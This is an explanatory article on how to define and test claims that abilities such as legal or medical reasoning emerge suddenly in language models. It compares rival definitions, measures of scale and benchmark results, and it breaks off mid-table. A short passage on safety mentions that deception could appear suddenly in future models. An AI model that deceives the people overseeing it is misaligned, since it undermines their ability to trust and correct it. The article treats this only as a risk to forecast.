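# Emergence of professional abilities in language models: how to define and detect it

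## What it means for an ability to emerge, and how to state the claim

An emergent ability of a language model is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Stricter definitions add that the ability appears sharply and that nobody could have predicted it. The word comes from physics and biology, and it spread through AI research after a 2022 survey collected dozens of tasks on which models did no better than guessing up to a certain size and much better beyond it. Such claims now reach people outside the field, such as a law firm told that a new model can suddenly review contracts, or a hospital told that one can suddenly interpret a case history. These claims are hard to judge, partly because "emerge" has at least half a dozen meanings in the literature, and the same test results can satisfy one and fail another.

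### Basic terms

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The model's predictions depend on its parameters, adjustable numbers that run into the billions in large models. Developers set these numbers mainly through pretraining, in which they run the model over an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, came in eight sizes. The largest has 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

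Pretraining loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The loss is the average, over the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

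A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking procedure, and a metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a score. The most common metric is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Scores also depend on how the tester asks the question. Few-shot prompting gives the model several solved examples before the real question, while zero-shot prompting gives it only the question, and neither changes the model's parameters.

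A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to scale, where scale is the quantity used to order the models (parameter count, training compute or pretraining loss). The best-known scaling laws describe the loss itself. In their simplest form they are power laws, L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Every tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by the same factor. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the survey that drew attention to emergence, reports that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers depend on this regularity when they try out ideas in small, cheap training runs and extrapolate to the full-sized one. Emergence became a topic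 because this extrapolation seemed to fail for some tasks.

### From physics to language models

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace the term "emergence" to the Victorian writer George Henry Lewes. Its modern use began with "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson argued that knowing the laws of elementary particles is not enough to work out how large aggregates of them will behave, because new properties appear at each level of complexity and need research of their own. Ten years later, John Hopfield applied the idea to networks of simple artificial neurons and asked whether computational abilities such as memory could arise as a collective property of many such units.

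In 2022 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt condensed Anderson's idea into one line: emergence is when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". This shifted the focus from levels of description, Anderson's subject, to what happens as some quantity grows. Wei and colleagues adopted Steinhardt's definition and narrowed it further. They count an ability as emergent when it is "not present in smaller models" but is present in larger ones. As scale increases, the score stays near the level of random guessing until some threshold, then climbs well above that level. Berti and colleagues counted 137 abilities in the survey's catalogue.

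Two of its cases, three-digit arithmetic and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), show what the evidence looked like. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports an arithmetic test of 2,000 random problems for each operation, in which only exact answers counted as correct. MMLU is a set of 15,908 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and accounting, so guessing gives 25%. The scores below come from the GPT-3 paper and *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), both with few-shot prompting.

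| GPT-3 version (parameters) | Three-digit addition | MMLU average |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 25.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 24.9% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 26.0% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 43.9% |

Wei and colleagues found the same pattern on MMLU in two other model families, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing on average, and models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better. They called the result striking because it could mean that answering knowledge questions across many subjects requires scaling past that threshold.

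Wei and colleagues date the emergence of three-digit addition and subtraction to the 13-billion-parameter model, yet that model solved only one addition problem in twelve. Most of the improvement came between 13 and 175 billion parameters, where GPT-3 has no intermediate version, so the data cannot show whether accuracy jumped abruptly or rose steeply but gradually. The small models also scored above zero. The smallest GPT-3 got 3 of the 2,000 additions right and the 6.7-billion version got 18, a sixfold improvement that is too small to see on an ordinary graph. The largest model's score depended heavily on the prompt, falling from 80.4% with several worked examples to 65.5% with one and 34.2% with none.

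Accuracy did not rise evenly across MMLU's 57 subjects. The largest GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and Hendrycks and colleagues single out Professional Law as one of the verbal subjects where accuracy stayed especially low. To try to improve on this, they trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, on some 2,000 extra law questions, which gave 32.8%, and then on 1.6 million case summaries as well, which gave 36.1%. The standard example of emergence on professional exams is therefore an average that includes law scores barely above chance, and it is not evidence that legal ability emerged at 175 billion parameters.

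A claim of emergence applies to a particular family of models built in a particular way, so "not present in smaller models" also needs to specify which smaller models. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained further on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9% on MMLU, more than the GPT-3 model with sixteen times as many parameters. Smaller models have also improved at arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 98.5 to 100% accuracy on simple addition for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, without any arithmetic-specific training after pretraining. Its problems differ from those used to test GPT-3, so the comparison is approximate. Wei and colleagues expected such changes and wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of the ability. They pointed to 14 tasks on which PaLM, a Google model, beat chance at 62 billion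 parameters while two older models with more than twice as many did not.

The survey's best illustration of unpredictability is Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at full size, and its developers suspected that a network that reads only from left to right was wrong for the task. Their explanation was reasonable but turned out to be wrong, because PaLM, which has the same left-to-right design, scored above chance when Google scaled it to 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

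### Why suddenness worries safety researchers

Sudden emergence is a concern when the ability is dangerous. On addition, a tester who followed the GPT-3 family upward in size would have seen a success rate under 1% in six successive models, then 8%, then 80%. If the ability had been helping with a cyberattack, the tester would have seen six reassuring results shortly before a model that could do it. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2022 argument by Deep Ganguli and colleagues that dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly during scaling. Wei and colleagues mention deception and the synthesis of harmful content among the risks that might exist only in future models, and add that such risks matter whether or not they fit the definition of emergence.

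If abilities grow gradually, a poor test result from today's model gives a developer some assurance about the next one. If they can improve suddenly, the result gives very little assurance, and the developer has to test each new model, perhaps several times during training. Alex Tamkin, then a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the general question to Quanta Magazine in *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024): "How do we not get surprised by the next generation of models?"

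### Rival definitions

Wei and colleagues' definition is the loosest of those that refer to scale. It requires a smaller model without the ability and a larger model with it. They add that one therefore could not have predicted the ability from smaller models, but this follows only for a forecaster who extrapolates the same flat score. Other measures may be changing while that score stays flat. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes a test that asked GPT-3 models of increasing size to name the first and second presidents of the United States. Tiny models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones identified the question as being about a president but favoured George Washington for both. Only still larger models got both right. The answers look like distinct stages of understanding, yet the loss on the correct answer fell smoothly throughout. By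 Wei and colleagues' definition, the ability to name the second president emerged, but someone tracking the loss could have predicted it.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University set a stricter test for emergence to argue that most reported cases fail it. They find emergent abilities intriguing because they are sharp, "transitioning seemingly instantaneously from not present to present", and unpredictable (quoted in Rogers and Luccioni, *Position*, 2023). Addition in GPT-3 easily passes the looser test. It fails the stricter one if the jump disappears under a metric that gives partial credit for nearly correct answers, and the Stanford group reported that the jump does disappear.

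Sharpness and unpredictability are separate properties, since researchers can foresee a steep rise in a score and fail to foresee a slow one. Both come in degrees. Rogers and Luccioni report that Jason Wei later suggested measuring unpredictability by how far ahead researchers can extrapolate. For some problems they can predict a large model's performance from models a thousand times smaller, while for others they cannot do so even from a model half the size. On this view, a claim of unpredictability should always state a distance and a method, as in "unpredictable from models ten times smaller, by extending the accuracy curve", so that others can check it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, treats an abrupt improvement on a scaling curve as necessary but not sufficient for emergence under current usage, and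 calls for a tighter definition without supplying one.

Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, define emergence by pretraining loss instead of model size. An ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly should therefore gain the ability at the same loss. They report such tipping points on MMLU and on a Chinese exam benchmark, under continuous metrics as well as accuracy. The definition has a clear advantage when developers keep getting more from smaller models, because an ability that appears in a smaller model than before is not automatically a counterexample. It is harder for outsiders to apply, since they seldom know a commercial model's pretraining loss.

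All these definitions treat each model as a single point on a curve. Rosie Zhao and colleagues, who train the same network repeatedly from different random starting values, treat it as one draw from a distribution. At a given scale, some training runs acquire an ability and others do not, and the chance of acquiring it grows with scale. A sudden jump between two published models may then be partly luck. By this definition, a gradual rise in the average score across many runs could still count as emergence, provided that each run either has the ability or lacks it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) similarly argues that capabilities arrive randomly and abruptly while the loss declines smoothly. Both can happen if, as Eric Michaud and colleagues hypothesize in work it cites, a model learns many separate skills, each in a jump, and the loss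 averages over them.

The term "emergence" is also ambiguous about time. It can mean that an ability is missing in one finished model and present in a larger one, or that it appears partway through the training of a single model. Researchers distinguish the second kind from grokking, in which a model suddenly begins to handle new examples long after it has fitted its training data. None of the three implies the others.

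The most demanding definition comes from the science of complex systems. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that AI research has borrowed the word and left its content behind. Their model case is a fluid. One could describe water by the position and momentum of each molecule, but a handful of bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass predict its flow perfectly well, and once one has them the molecules no longer matter. Emergence means that a system has become organised so that a shorter description of this kind works. They list five conditions, of which at least some must hold:

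- scaling, where adding components produces a new internal organisation
- criticality, where the organisation changes rapidly at some value of a control variable
- compression, where the system builds compact internal representations and uses them
- novel bases, where it finds a small internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- generalisation, where what it gained on one task serves for different ones

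Abruptness appears in only one of the five and is neither required nor sufficient for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a program may fail until the programmer adds the last line and then work perfectly, and nobody would call that emergence. They are also wary of crediting a network with spontaneous organisation when its developers have adjusted every component by training it on vast amounts of human writing. For such systems, they want evidence from inside the network. One candidate comes from a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It turned out to contain a representation of the board, but they see only weak evidence that the network uses it.

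Berti and colleagues largely accept this standard and turn it into three questions. Does a compact internal mechanism track the ability? Does tampering with the mechanism change the behaviour? Can one predict the behaviour from the mechanism without going back to the individual weights? They concede that nobody has tried to answer these questions for most of the 137 catalogued abilities. This definition goes deeper than the others, but in practice we cannot currently use it to determine whether legal or medical abilities are emergent.

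The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) also starts from complexity science but is less strict. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, he argues that the abilities of neural networks, such as recognising cats, are emergent in the full sense because they belong to the network as a whole and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single neurons. But nearly everything a network learns meets this criterion, so it cannot help anyone decide whether contract review emerged in one model and spelling did not. The mathematical theory of Shu and colleagues does not help with this either, because it defines emergent intelligence as a property of a network design, which exists when performance approaches a limit as data, model size and training steps all grow without bound. This definition cannot be used to identify when a particular skill emerged.

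At the looser end, some researchers call an ability emergent if developers did not train the model for it specifically. Krakauer and colleagues list a study of tax law by John Nay and others as an example. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) opens with the excitement about the "emergent capabilities" of language models on legal tasks, and mentions that ChatGPT had received low but passing grades in law school exams. The paper itself found that GPT-3 beat earlier systems at applying statutes to facts but still made clear mistakes. These findings describe how good a model is without comparing it with a series of smaller models or identifying a threshold, so they cannot support a claim of emergence under any definition that involves scale. Marketing and journalism use the word even more loosely, and "emerging legal skills" often means only that scores went up.

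### Sudden ability and sudden usefulness

Much confusion in professional settings arises because a tool can suddenly become useful even though the ability behind it has grown steadily.

Before a company changes hands, the buyer's lawyers check its contracts for change-of-control clauses, which allow the other party to end the contract or demand a say if the company gets a new owner. Missing one can mean losing a major customer the day after the purchase. Suppose a firm's lawyers reread every contract unless their software finds at least 98% of these clauses, and four successive versions of the software find 90, 94, 97 and 98.5%. The first three versions save no hours of rereading, and the fourth saves most of them. The fourth looks like a breakthrough to the partners, although the software's ability improved gradually. The jump in hours saved is real, but it comes from the firm's 98% rule.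 A firm with a 93% rule would have seen the jump two versions earlier.

Quanta Magazine reports that Jason Wei responded to Koyejo's Stanford group in the dispute about metrics by saying that only the right answer matters for abilities like arithmetic. That is hard to dispute as a claim about usefulness, because an almost correct sum is of little use on an invoice. The Stanford group's claim was about how the ability grows, which partial credit can reveal and exact marking can hide, so both claims can be true of the same model.

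A model's score can also rise sharply with scale while the model remains too weak to rely on for professional advice. On MMLU, the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, nearly 20 points above the smaller GPT-3 models, which is as sharp a change as any in the survey. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that experts would score about 90%, and people without special training, whom they recruited online, scored 34.5%.

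A model can suddenly become much more useful without itself changing. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use "harness" to mean the code around a model that builds its prompts, calls external tools and keeps track of its work. A harness that lets a model search a folder of contracts, so that nobody has to paste in one page at a time, may quickly turn a capability the model already had into a working product.

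Forecasters need to track different things depending on whether usefulness or the ability itself jumps. When usefulness jumps because a steadily growing ability crosses a known threshold, they need a fine-grained measure of the ability and an accurate statement of where the threshold is. Neither helps much when the ability itself jumps. Safety planners need to consider both cases, because criminals also have a threshold at which a tool becomes worth using.

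### A claim that can be tested

"Legal reasoning emerges in large models" is too vague to refute. A testable claim must specify seven things before anyone runs the test: the ability, the set of tasks, the measure of scale, the metric, the baseline, the size and width of the jump, and the smooth alternative. The cases above show what goes wrong without them. The MMLU average was taken as evidence of legal ability that was absent. The GPT-3 addition results had no agreed threshold for counting the ability as present, so a score of 8.4% was treated as the point where it emerged.

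Two of the seven need a word of explanation. The baseline is the score one could get without the ability. For multiple-choice questions that is the rate of lucky guesses, but in professional work there is usually some cheap trick that beats guessing, and a model should have to beat the trick. The smooth alternative is the gradual curve that the results would follow if nothing special happened. Without it a claim of suddenness has no opponent, since any rise looks steep if the points are far enough apart. A convenient choice is the logistic curve,

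p(C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ C − m)))

where p is the success rate, C is training compute, m marks the midpoint and k sets the steepness. On this curve the climb from 10% to 70% takes about 3/k factors of ten in compute. With k = 3 it takes one factor of ten, and with k = 1.5 it takes two. "Sudden" then has a numerical meaning.

The table fills in the template for finding change-of-control clauses. All its figures are invented for illustration.

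| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ability | Finding change-of-control clauses in commercial contracts, including those that never use the phrase |
| Set of tasks | 400 unpublished contracts, half of them with one such clause; two lawyers mark each contract and a third settles disagreements |
| Measure of scale | Training compute, in eight models from one developer that differ only in size and amount of training text, from 10^21 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, each about three times the one before |
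| Metric | Share of the 200 clauses for which the model quotes the right passage; false alarms on the other 200 contracts reported alongside |
| Baseline | A keyword search, which finds 45% of the clauses |
| Size and width of the jump | From below 10% to above 70% within a tenfold increase in compute |
| Smooth alternative | A logistic curve with k of 1.5 or less |

Suppose the eight models, from smallest to largest, find 3, 4, 6, 9, 38, 74, 83 and 88% of the clauses, with few false alarms. Did the ability emerge?

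The ability counts as emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition, because five models do worse than a keyword search and three do better. It would still count if the scores had climbed in eight even steps, since the definition doesn't require a sudden jump.

By the Stanford criterion, the rise is sharp, but whether it was unpredictable depends on the forecaster's tools. The score rises from 9 to 74% over exactly a tenfold increase in compute, which meets the stated width and looks much too steep for the smooth alternative. Someone who had only the scores of the four smallest models and extended their trend along a logistic curve would have predicted about 18% for the sixth model, which scored 74%. Someone who had recorded the probability that each small model gave to the correct passage might have come much closer. If so, the ability was sharp on this metric but predictable, and it did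 not emerge by the stricter definition.

The ability easily meets Du and colleagues' definition, but this means little here because loss falls as compute rises within one model family, so ranking the models by loss or by compute gives the same order. The definition's distinctive claim is that models of different sizes gain the ability at the same loss. To test that claim, the developer would have to add, for example, a small model trained long enough for its loss to match the sixth model's.

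Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, whether the ability emerged depends on the fifth model, which found 38% of the clauses. One training run isn't enough to settle the question. Ten runs at the same scale might all find about 38%, or four might find about 80% and six about 5%, for a similar average. Only the second outcome would be emergence in this sense. It would matter to a buyer because two models with identical specifications could differ completely in whether they can do the job.

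Krakauer and colleagues would not consider the eight scores enough to establish emergence. They would want to know whether the larger models contain a compact representation of who controls a company, whether the models use it for clauses with quite different wording, and whether disabling it destroys the ability. Models that had merely stored several thousand typical phrasings could produce the same scores.

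In the loose sense, the ability was "emerging" from the second model onward, when the score rose from 3% to 4%. The firm with the 98% rule would still reread every contract, because even the largest model misses 24 of 200 clauses.

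## Choosing the measure of scale

The worked example on change-of-control clauses assumed eight models from one developer that differed only in size and amount of training text. People who test models on professional work seldom have such a series. They have whatever models are on the market, and they must choose a measure of scale to order them by before they can ask whether an ability appeared suddenly. The same scores can look abrupt on one measure and gradual on another, because suddenness depends on both how much the score rose and how much the scale increased over that rise.

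### Parameter count within one family

Parameter count is the clearest measure of scale when a developer has trained several sizes of one design on the same text. If the largest model can do something that the smallest cannot, size is the most likely reason. Developers of open models also publish parameter counts, so outsiders can repeat the test.

In an early example from medicine, Karan Singhal and colleagues at Google tested three sizes of PaLM in 2022 on MedQA, a set of four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. With a few solved examples in the prompt, accuracy was about 26% at 8 billion parameters, 41% at 62 billion and 59% at 540 billion. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM further trained on tasks phrased as instructions, scored about 35%, 46% and 60% at the same sizes. Google built the medical version, Med-PaLM, only from the largest Flan-PaLM, so its results don't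 show how accuracy changes with size.

The smallest PaLM scored at chance and the largest scored well above it, so the ability to answer these questions emerged in Wei and colleagues' sense. On this evidence, it emerged gradually. Each step up in size multiplied the parameters by eight or nine, and the two steps added 15 and 18 points, which is close to a straight line against the logarithm of size. Three sizes are too few to rule out a jump between two of them. The starting point also depends on training, since extra training alone lifted the 8-billion-parameter model from chance to well above it.

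LegalBench is a collection of legal reasoning tasks, such as deciding whether a fact raises a particular legal issue or working out what a clause means. Vals AI, a testing company, ranks 151 models on these tasks in *LegalBench*, which it updated in October 2026. The ranking includes several model families in more than one size.

| Family (developer) | Parameters | LegalBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
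| Llama 2 (Meta) | 7, 13 and 70 billion | 51.9, 53.7 and 62.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 7 and 72 billion | 69.6 and 79.4% |
| GPT OSS (OpenAI) | 20 and 120 billion | 70.9 and 75.9% |
| Gemma 2 (Google) | 9 and 27 billion | 68.1 and 68.0% |

A tenfold increase in parameters raised scores by about ten points in both Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. Neither family shows a jump like the one in GPT-3's addition scores, but two or three sizes per family are too few to reveal one.

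The other two families show that models can share a name and still be hard to compare by size. Google trained the smaller Gemma 2 model to imitate a larger model's predictions and gave the 27-billion-parameter model more text, so the pair differs in more than size. The GPT OSS models are mixtures of experts, networks divided into many blocks, only a few of which process each token. The larger one has nearly six times as many parameters in total but uses only about 1.4 times as many for each token. A tester has to say which count they are using, because a five-point gain is modest for a nearly sixfold increase in parameters but steep for a 1.4-fold increase.

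Across model families, parameter count predicts performance as poorly on LegalBench as it did on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 by seven points. Specialised training further weakens the link between size and performance. *SteuerLLM* (2026) presents a 28-billion-parameter model for German tax law and a test of 115 university exam questions. The model consistently outscored general-purpose models of similar size and, in several cases, much larger ones. Its developers conclude that specialised data and changes to the design matter more than size for such work. The training material and the test both derive from real tax-law exams, which may inflate the specialised model's scores. Even so, a chart of these scores against size would mislead anyone looking for the scale at which ability in tax law emerges.

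### Release order

Most claims about professional work put models in order of release, because the dates are public and buyers notice when a new model can do something the old one could not. But a release date does not measure any property of the model. Between two releases, a developer may have changed the model's size, its training text, its post-training and how much text it can read at once. The time between releases also varies, and may be six months for one pair and six weeks for the next.

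*Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys: A Case Study in Legal Capabilities Emergence* (Nay, Karamardian and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of this kind in law. It uses US tax law because most of the authority is in two places, the Internal Revenue Code and the Treasury regulations, and because many tax questions have one definite answer. A Python program generated multiple-choice questions with random names, facts and amounts, along with the correct option, an explanation and a citation to the deciding provision. Since the questions were new, no model could have memorised them from the internet.

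The questions were of seven types, with 100 questions each. Three types were based on the regulations and four on the Code. One type asks whether a business may choose how the tax authorities classify it. Another concerns tax basis, the figure from which the law measures gain or loss on a sale. In one example, Zahra owns property worth $41,000 with a basis of $33,000. She dies and leaves it to Dylan, who later sells it for $37,000. The model must choose among seven amounts. The right answer is a loss of $4,000, because the property's value at Zahra's death becomes Dylan's basis.

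The researchers put the questions to four OpenAI models: davinci (the most capable GPT-3), text-davinci-002 (an early GPT-3.5), gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They also varied the instructions and the legal text that came with each question, and collected 28,700 answers, or 41 full runs through the 700 questions. GPT-4 marked all the answers, including its own, which is a smaller concern here because it had the answer key and only had to compare each answer with the correct option. In a preliminary check, it marked nearly all of a sample correctly. Its rare mistakes were on answers from davinci, which sometimes picked several conflicting options at once.

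Accuracy rose with each release on both exams, and the choice of model was the main factor that consistently raised it. GPT-4 did best by a wide margin when given the correct legal provision, worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Even then, it fell short of a professional tax lawyer, whom Nay and colleagues would expect to answer almost perfectly.

Nay and colleagues interpret the rise in scores across releases as "the emergence of tax law understanding" and suggest that legal understanding may belong in the catalogue of 137 emergent abilities. The experiment could not establish that, because it orders four products by release and not by scale. The researchers call them "increasingly large models", but OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size at release. The models' context windows also differed, from 2,049 tokens for davinci to 8,192 for GPT-4, and the researchers sometimes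 had to cut the supplied law to fit the smaller ones. The chance of guessing correctly varied too, since some questions had four options and others ten. Most importantly, a score that rises at every release has no flat stretch followed by a threshold. "Capabilities emergence" in this paper means improvement from one release to the next. The study is good evidence of that improvement, because every model was tested on the same unseen questions.

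A first success is even harder to place on an axis. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme later asked advanced models to find ways of minimising US tax (*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, 2025), and one model came up with an apparently novel strategy. This is more impressive than choosing among seven amounts, but a single discovery comes without a series of earlier results, so it doesn't show whether earlier models were close.

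LegalBench offers a longer record. Neel Guha and colleagues published it in 2023 with 162 tasks and results for 20 models, and the Vals AI ranking covers models from that period to October 2026. In that ranking, GPT-3.5 scores 64.4%, GPT-4 Turbo 80.5%, GPT-5 86.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 87.0%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scores 88.56%. OpenAI's largest gain, 16 points, came early, and its later models have added less than seven points in total. Legal reasoning may have emerged with GPT-4 and then levelled off, or the test may have had too few hard questions left to measure later models' progress. The dates do not help to decide between these explanations.

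Release date does not reliably rank models by ability. GPT-5.2 scored three points below GPT-5 on LegalBench, and GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model from 2025, scored 50.1%, less than the smallest Llama 2 from 2023. People who chart progress by date usually avoid such dips by plotting only the best model to date. This is a reasonable way to show the best performance available at each date, but it leaves out every model that scored below an earlier one, so the plotted line can rise only in jumps.

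GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, extends the same kind of record to 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and accountants. Models produce work such as a brief or a spreadsheet, and experienced professionals compare it with a human expert's version without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. GPT-4o, from 2024, won or tied about one in eight, and GPT-5 nearly four in ten. OpenAI described progress among its leading models as roughly linear over time. GPT-5.2 then reached 70.9% in December 2025, four months after GPT-5. Plotted by date, that is a jump of more than 30 points, but without a measure of scale other than time, nobody can tell whether professional skill jumped or OpenAI's models improved a lot in general during those four months. An average over 44 occupations also does not show whether any one of them, such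 as law, followed the same path.

### Training compute

Training compute has a better claim to be a measure of scale, because it combines the size of a model with the amount of text it learned from. For an ordinary network a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it. For the largest GPT-3, which read about 300 billion tokens, this gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, in line with the published figure. In a mixture of experts, N is the number of parameters at work on each token.

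N and D are hard to find. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) notes in its report on a disclosure by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish. Outsiders have to estimate both numbers, and the errors multiply. Doubling the true number of parameters and tripling the true number of tokens overstates compute by a factor of six. The template for change-of-control clauses defined a jump as a rise within a tenfold increase in compute, so a sixfold error for one model could create or hide such a jump.

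In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the public estimates have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that were the most capable anywhere at the time. McCandlish clarified that this includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026). The largest models may still have used more, and Anthropic has not given a figure for each model.

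Even accurate compute figures would be an imperfect measure of scale. Kaplan argues that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability, so compute is no longer a good guide to what a model can do. Suppose a company's models of 2024, 2025 and 2026 each took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and each was much better at law than the last. On a chart of performance against compute, they would sit almost directly above one another, and gradual improvement would look like a sudden jump.

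A tester can compare models trained with different algorithms by converting each model's compute into the amount an older algorithm would have needed for the same result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching the result of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would have taken 36 times as much compute in 2024. But the paper's estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, so the correction over two years could be anything from 1 to 2,500. The correction may also differ between models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, mixtures of experts save a tenth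 of the compute at 10^20 FLOP and multiply efficiency by four at 10^25. Compute is therefore most useful as a measure where the algorithms stay fixed, which favours comparisons within a family of models from a single developer.

### Pretraining loss

Du and colleagues define emergence in terms of pretraining loss, which avoids this difficulty because better algorithms, better text and more computation all lower it. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Until late 2026, outsiders had little chance to use it for commercial models. OpenAI then published the pretraining losses of its models back to GPT-3.5 on November 22, and Anthropic responded with its own on December 4.

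The figures in the table show that pretraining loss leaves out the effect of later training. After pretraining, developers train a model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks such as coding problems and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to success. This can greatly improve the model's work without changing its pretraining loss. The table lists the losses beside Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article.

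| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A chart of a legal skill against loss for these models would show a vertical rise at 0.90 and then a drop at lower loss. OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses also cannot share a chart because, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out, each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The index values need some caution too, since Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's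 models in their public one.

The relation between loss and ability has also changed over time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of capability did not speed up as much. A developer can also change the loss without changing the finished model much, for instance by altering how the last phase of pretraining winds down. Loss, measured on one fixed body of text, remains the best axis for a developer comparing its own models straight after pretraining. But it omits a later stage of training that matters a great deal for the finished products that lawyers and doctors use.

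### Capability indices

A capability index orders models by what they can do after all their training. Ho and colleagues built theirs because single benchmarks cover too narrow a range. Every early model scores near zero on a hard one, and every recent model scores near 100% on an easy one. They gathered 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, and fitted one equation to all of them:

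score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the same S-shaped logistic function as in the smooth alternative for change-of-control clauses. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b is how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point, and it is high when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. A fitting program adjusts the three sets of numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Because shifting or stretching the whole scale would fit equally well, Ho and colleagues fix it by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

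On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks, because a chain of benchmarks shared with other models connects them. The calculation uses neither dates nor compute. The research group Epoch AI maintains an updated version, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which uses a different numerical scale. Anthropic's in-house index is a variant of the Epoch index.

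A hypothetical example shows the effect such an axis can have. Developer A releases a model every six months, and a law firm tests each one on the same 500 lease disputes. In spring 2026, developer B releases two cheaper models, and the firm tests those too.

| Model | Release | Capability index | Disputes decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | January 2024 | 120 | 12% |
| A2 | July 2024 | 122 | 14% |
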